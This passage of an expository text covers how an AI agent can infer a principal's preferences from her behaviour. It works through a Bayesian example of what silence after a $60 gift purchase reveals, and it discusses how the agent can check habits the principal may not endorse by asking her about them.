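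The group-to-person formula offers a compromise for preferences that are not private. An agent can start with what it knows of her at home as the "group average" for her conduct at work, and replace it with what it observes there. Her liking for short messages would carry over at first. Permission to spend money should not, because at work the money belongs to her employer.

### What silence means

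Suppose an agent sends a $60 hamper, reports it, and hears nothing. The principal may be content, may not have read the report, or may be annoyed but too busy to complain. In *Reading the Room*, a refusal to engage was itself the penalty. A user may also reject an answer silently by having the agent generate another, which *Decision Context* counts as a cue.

Silence is stronger evidence of approval when she would have been more likely to object if she minded. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she approves of the price, and that she would stay silent 95% of the time if she did. If she would complain 30% of the time when she minded, her silence raises the probability of approval from 50% to 58%, because 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.58. If she would complain 90% of the time, her silence raises it to 90%.

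Repeated silence adds less evidence than it seems to. If she never opens the reports, she is silent the tenth time for the same reason as the first. The agent can make her silence more informative by stating the price in the first line of its message and checking whether she opened the message.

Another remedy is to wait before drawing a conclusion. *Not Yet in the Profile* (2026) describes a system that stores unsettled interpretations of a user's behavior separately, hidden from the model doing the task, until later interactions settle them. The system also learns when to commit to an interpretation for each user. In the hamper case, the agent would keep "probably accepts $60" on hold until she commented on a price or chose one herself.

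### Habits the principal would not endorse

Even perfect observation shows only what someone does. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that a gift chosen for a friend reveals little about the giver's own taste. In its example, a user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine asks for a bottle without naming a brand. Agents that work from fragments of the record, such as past purchases and a bad review, order the wrong wine or none. The paper proposes a memory that stores conclusions about what the user wants now instead of a log of what she did.

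That helps with tastes, but some habits are harder to interpret. A manager may answer senior colleagues within the hour and trainees after a week, without ever having decided to. An agent that learned from her outbox would put the trainees last. More data would make this worse, because the formula gives her observed average more weight as n grows, and that average would become a more accurate estimate of a habit she might be ashamed of.

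An agent should not simply follow what a principal says she wants instead of what she does, because both can differ from what she would accept on reflection. When users wrote permission rules in advance, some later approved actions they had ruled out.

When they conflict, or when a habit affects other people, the agent can describe the pattern and let her judge it. It might write, "You usually reply to trainees about a week later than to directors. Should I order your drafts the same way?" She may say yes because only the directors' messages are urgent. If she is surprised, the agent has avoided treating an oversight as her preference.
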